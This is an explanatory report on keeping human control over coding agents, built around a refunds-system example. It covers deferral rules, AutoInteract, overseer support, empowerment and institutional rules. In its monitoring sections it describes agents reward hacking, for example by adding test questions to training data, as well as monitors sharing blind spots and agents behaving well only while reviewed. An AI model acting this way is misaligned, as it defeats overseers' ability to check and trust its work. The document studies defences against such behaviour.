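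Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers who examined the exact changes to the code were more careful about several kinds of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the real rates could be quite different.

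The survey also shows why a firm needs to review plans as well as risky actions. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in over a risky command. A firm that reviews only risky actions could miss an agent that spends all day building the wrong refund system.

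As the AI becomes stronger, the person will find fewer errors in its plans, but can still reject a plan that pursues the wrong goal. Reviewing risky steps will stop working before reviewing plans does, once the person can no longer tell what a step will do. They can still delay a step by refusing it, but their refusals will be little better than random.

### Agents that know when to ask

If an AI system can identify the cases that need a person, nobody has to decide in advance which steps to review. In an approach called learning to defer, the system learns from past cases where it tends to be wrong and where a particular person tends to be right. It then hands that person the cases they would handle better.

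Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right about a case, *h* the chance that the person is right, *L* the loss from a mistake and *k* the cost of asking. The AI should ask when

(*h* − *a*)*L* > *k*

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs £100 and asking an engineer costs £2 of their time. If the AI is right 90% of the time on one kind of claim and the engineer 95%, asking prevents £5 of errors on average, so the AI should ask. If the AI improves to 94%, asking prevents only £1 of errors, so the AI should decide alone. It should also decide alone when it is right 60% of the time and the engineer 55%. Many simpler systems would ask in that case, because their decisions to ask are based only on how uncertain the AI is.

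This rule could let a team beat its stronger member, because the AI would use the person only where the person is better. But *a* and *h* can be hard to learn. A program that classifies scans can learn them from thousands of scans with known diagnoses, but Mozannar and colleagues point out that nobody has a record of the right moments to interrupt a person during a long job. In Magentic-UI, they told the lead agent to ask for help only after the other agents had failed. The person's reliability also changes during the day. Turan notes that most work on deferral treats it as fixed, but cites one method, FALCON, that allows for fatigue.

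*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a cruder rule that developers can use now. The agent asks a person when its chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. The last two conditions are better safeguards than the first because they still apply when the agent is wrongly confident, which is when it most needs to ask. In the Oversight Game, agents learned to ask at nearly all the risky points, but the overseer was another model.

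#### AutoInteract

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Jason Weston of the co-improvement proposal, published a method for training agents to work with people. They point out that developers usually train agents on tasks with all the requirements given at the start, whereas real users leave things out, change their minds and report that a fix hasn't worked.

The AutoInteract method first uses records of real people working with coding agents to build simulated users with different habits, such as being vague or objecting often. It then turns a programming task that already has automatic tests into a conversation in which the simulated user reveals or corrects the requirements over several turns. It keeps the conversation only if the model in training usually fails the task and a stronger model usually solves it. The model in training writes the last reply, and its reward depends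 on whether the code passes the original tests.

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3.5 and compared them with the untrained versions and with versions trained on the same tasks without the conversations. The first two columns of results cover 706 competitive programming problems, and the third covers 109 jobs on larger software projects. Correction effort is the number of times the simulated user had to correct the model on those jobs, counting each small nudge as a fifth of a correction.

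| Model | Problem stated at once | Problem revealed in conversation | Software jobs | Correction effort per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, untrained | 36.8% | 23.0% | 6.0% | 3.78 |
| Smaller, ordinary training | 37.1% | 36.7% | 17.0% | 6.73 |
| Smaller, AutoInteract | 42.8% | 43.2% | 20.6% | 6.58 |
| Larger, untrained | 60.9% | 37.2% | 34.9% | 2.91 |
| Larger, ordinary training | 61.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% | 2.40 |
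| Larger, AutoInteract | 60.8% | 50.6% | 38.5% | 3.44 |

The clearest improvement is on problems that users reveal gradually in conversation. The larger model did no better than before when it received the whole problem at once, so it must have become better at using what the user told it along the way. Its improvement on software jobs is much less certain because it amounts to about 8 more successes in 218 attempts.

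The models trained with AutoInteract also needed more correction than the untrained ones, possibly because they attempted more, but the method has not yet made the user's job easier. It could make an agent very good at following corrections, but it doesn't teach the agent when to ask for one, because the conversation is already over when the model writes the reply that earns the reward.

Following corrections remains useful with a stronger AI, because the AI still has to find out what the shop wants. If learning to defer works perfectly, however, a better agent asks the engineer for help less often, so the engineer loses influence and practice even though no one has made a mistake.

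### Support for the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues start with the person who does the checking. They propose a set of measures for developers and employers to use together.

Some of these measures deliberately slow the person down. The engineer might have to write down what a change ought to do before seeing what the agent did, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving it. Other measures help a person who has lost track of the work. The agent can group related changes and present a summary, which somebody sometimes checks against the full record. Two of Magentic-UI's twelve users had trouble returning to a task they had left running, and two others suggested adding a summary of where each task stood.

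Employers can also require breaks, rotate people between overseeing agents and other work, and have them regularly do the job without AI. They can separate the roles of user and overseer, so that the person who wants the refund code finished doesn't also decide whether it is safe.

Overseers probably need help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, and half said both. Experiments support making people think first, but nobody has tested the full set of remedies on people who oversee agents.

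Planting known errors in the agents' work may be the most useful measure, because it lets the employer estimate what share of real errors the engineer would catch. If the engineer finds 14 of 20, the best estimate is 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could be between about 46% and 88%. The employer can order a rest or more training when the rate falls. However, the method tests only whether people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use this monitoring to judge staff performance. An engineer who expects that may refuse far too many changes.

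At best, these measures make a person as good as an expert who is rested and in practice. If the AI's work goes beyond what such an expert can judge, more rest will not help. Practice without AI is still worthwhile then. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that "a name in an escalation table does not preserve operational skill," and the shop needs somebody who can process refunds when the agents are off.

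### AI that helps people check AI

The remaining way to check work that people can't judge alone is to use more AI. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check already stopped many more dangerous commands than the testers did.

AI can also help people make better checks of their own. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, train a language model to find evidence that a recommendation has missed. They score each set of findings by

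best expected result with the recommendation and the findings − best expected result with the recommendation alone

If a program predicts heart disease from an X-ray, for example, Guo and colleagues' language model reads the radiologist's report and looks for signs that should change the prediction. A finding scores zero if the prediction already reflects it, however important it is. In one test, the researchers made a prediction that deliberately ignored signs of fluid in and around the lungs, and the model learned to point them out. In controlled studies, its findings also improved decisions by people and by other language models.

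The score is also useful for thinking about control. If it falls to zero for everything the engineer knows, the engineer no longer has any information that would improve the agents' decisions.

#### How well AI monitors do

Other monitors look for cheating. An agent that has to raise a score may do so without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to train a classifier may add the test questions to the training data. Li and colleagues tested eight models on 169 records of agents' research, each with at least one hack. Half of the records were more than a million characters long, and the researchers had inserted most of the hacks themselves.

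The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the offending commands in the average record, and 70% of the commands it flagged were real hacks. It scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines the two, and six of the other seven models scored below 53. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so a firm might catch more cheats than these figures suggest. But the test included no honest records, so we can't tell from it how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

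#### Who checks the checker

A second AI can monitor the refund agent, but then somebody has to check the monitor. If the engineer can't judge the agent's work, they may not be able to judge the monitor's verdict on it either.

Adding monitors helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 27% of the hacks. If their misses are independent, two monitors together miss about 7% and three miss about 2%. But if none of them can detect a kind of hack that makes up 15% of the total, they will miss at least 15% together, however many there are. Monitors trained on similar data may well share such a blind spot.

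The final check in the chain has to be something that doesn't depend on another AI's opinion. In software, that can be a test that runs the code. When Li and colleagues replaced such tests with an AI judge while preparing AutoInteract's training data, the trained model's average score fell from 34.0 to 25.0. For the refunds system, the final check could be the bank's own record of who received money. Many important questions, such as whether a new fraud rule is fair, can't be checked against a record like this.

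Of these methods, AI checking holds up best as AI gets stronger, because the checkers can improve at the same pace. But it moves effective authority from the engineer to the monitor. The engineer no longer judges the work, but can still choose the monitors, compare their verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of the work, and repeat the comparison whenever the monitors or the agents change.

### Training AI to increase what people can do

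Most training rewards an AI for finishing tasks. Some researchers would reward it for leaving people with more power over what happens, using a measure called empowerment. The measure comes from information theory and, in its usual form, is the largest amount of information that a person's choice of action *A* can carry about a later state of the world *S*:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among the available actions.

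If an engineer has four buttons that each reliably produce a different result, anyone who sees the result can work out which button the engineer pressed, so the engineer has 2 bits of empowerment. If an agent changes the system so that two of the buttons do the same thing, only three results are possible and empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. If the agent makes all four buttons produce the one result it wants, the engineer still has four buttons but no empowerment. Empowerment is therefore closer to a measure of effective authority than of formal authority.

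*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant on code that people wrote without it. The assistant should write only the predictable parts, so another model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the method picks the longest one whose overall probability stays above a threshold. If every next piece of text has a 95% probability and the threshold is 50%, the assistant learns to write 13 pieces and stop, because the overall probability is 51% for 13 pieces and 49% for 14. The person then makes the next hard-to-predict choice, which is more likely to be a real design decision.

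The assistant doesn't need to guess the person's goal, so it avoids one of the problems with assistance games. But predictable code isn't always safe. If most programmers forget the same security check, predictable code will leave it out. The measure also counts possible results regardless of their value, so a screen with a thousand shades of blue scores almost 10 bits, while a reliable stop button scores 1.

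It also matters whose actions count as *A*. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the agent's own actions, and treats a high score as a sign that the agent is capable. With that choice, the same formula would reward an agent for gaining power over its surroundings. If the formula uses people's actions instead, its designers have to choose which people to count. Empower counts the programmer at the keyboard. That choice matters because giving one person more control can leave another with less. For example, an agent that lets an engineer cancel any refund with one click empowers the engineer, but a customer waiting for money has less control than before.

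A stronger AI could still follow the empowerment objective, because a person doesn't have to be better at the task to have choices. An agent that could design the whole refunds system would deliberately leave parts of it to the engineer, even if that made the system worse. Empowerment is therefore a way to collaborate when the goal is to give people choices, and a shop that wants only the best refunds system would have no reason to use it.

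### Rules for institutions

A firm can also write rules that apply no matter how good its agents become. These rules have less experimental support than the other methods, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning.

#### Reserved decisions

A reserved decision is one that a named person must make. The shop might reserve how much fraud to tolerate, what the agents may do without asking, and whether to restart them after an emergency stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that each case sent to a person include the decision's owner, the options, the evidence for them, and what stays paused until the person answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar rule, under which an agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

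The danger is that the named person will sign whatever the agents recommend. Keeping the list of reserved decisions short helps, since an owner who makes three a month can discuss each one properly. So does reserving decisions about what the shop wants, which people can still make even when the agents know far more about the code.

#### Tested rights to stop and replace

European law already requires high-risk systems to have a way for people to stop them. But a shop that can't work without its agents will hesitate to stop them. Suppose the agents pay 400 refunds a day, and the staff can process 60 by hand. Three days without the agents would leave more than 1,000 customers waiting. The owner might keep running a system they doubt to avoid the backlog.

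The shop can find this out in advance by switching the agents off for a morning every few months. It can also try another supplier's model on a copy of the system, to see whether the instructions and records are good enough for a replacement to use. These tests still work when the AI is much better than the staff, because the staff only have to keep a basic service going. The tests cost some sales and overtime, and a rival that skips them can charge less, so firms may need a law or an agreement to keep running them.

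#### Limits on how fast authority moves

A firm can hand over one type of decision to its agents at a time, and only after they have a good record of making it under supervision. The length of record needed depends on what rate of harmful changes the firm will accept. If a share *p* of changes is harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful ones in *n* changes is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 change in 1,000 is harmful, an engineer therefore has to review about 3,000 changes without finding a harmful one. If the engineer would notice only half of the harmful changes, the number doubles to about 6,000.

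If the agents make 100 changes of that type a week, reaching 3,000 takes 30 weeks. By then the supplier may have released a new model, and the old model's record will be weak evidence of how the new one performs. A shop that applied the rule strictly might never hand over anything. It could accept weaker evidence where mistakes do little damage, since ruling out a mistake rate of 1 in 100 takes only about 300 changes, or three weeks. For the payments code, it may be right never to complete the handover.

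The rule slows the shop down most when the agents are improving fastest. It also fails if the agents behave well only while people are reviewing them, so the shop has to keep checking a sample of their work after the handover.

### One engineer's week with four agents

No single method protects all four parts of control, so the engineer's team needs a combination. The four agents produce 24 changes an hour, or 960 in a 40-hour week. Reading them all carefully, at 15 minutes each, would take 240 hours, a full week's work for six engineers. In the combination below, the engineer reads only the riskiest 5%. The times are assumptions, except those that follow from the earlier example.

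| Measure | Part of control it protects | Engineer's hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the goal, the fraud limit and the reserved decisions with the owner | Goal | 1 |
| Edit one plan per agent each day, at 15 minutes per plan | Plan | 5 |
| Answer two questions per agent each day, at 5 minutes per question | Plan | 3.3 |
| Read the riskiest 48 changes | Approval | 12 |
| Write down what each of the 48 should do before opening it, at 2 minutes each | Approval | 1.6 |
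| Check two planted errors | Approval | 0.5 |
| Read 8 changes chosen at random from the rest | Approval and undoing | 2 |
| Work on the refunds code without AI | Plan, approval and undoing | 2 |
| Switch the agents off for two hours every three months | Stopping and undoing | 0.2 |

The total is just under 28 hours. An AI monitor rates the risk of all 960 changes, which takes the engineer no time beyond reading the changes it selects. Changes to the payments code and any irreversible changes go to the engineer whatever the monitor's rating, and if that comes to more than 48 changes a week, the hours go up.

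The sample of eight is the weakest part. After a year the engineer will have read 416 of the changes the monitor considered safe. If none of them was harmful, the engineer can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 in 140 of all the changes the monitor considers safe are harmful, but at that rate there could still be six harmful changes a week. The shop therefore has to be able to reverse mistakes nobody caught, by keeping backups, holding large payments for a day, and limiting how much the agents can pay out in an hour.

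I would leave out the empowerment objective for now because the shop buys its agents and can't retrain them, and because it's still unclear how much the customers' choices should count in the measure.

About 24 of the 28 hours depend on the number of agents, at roughly 6 hours per agent. An engineer who did nothing else could therefore oversee six agents this way. Adding a seventh would require a second engineer or fewer checks.
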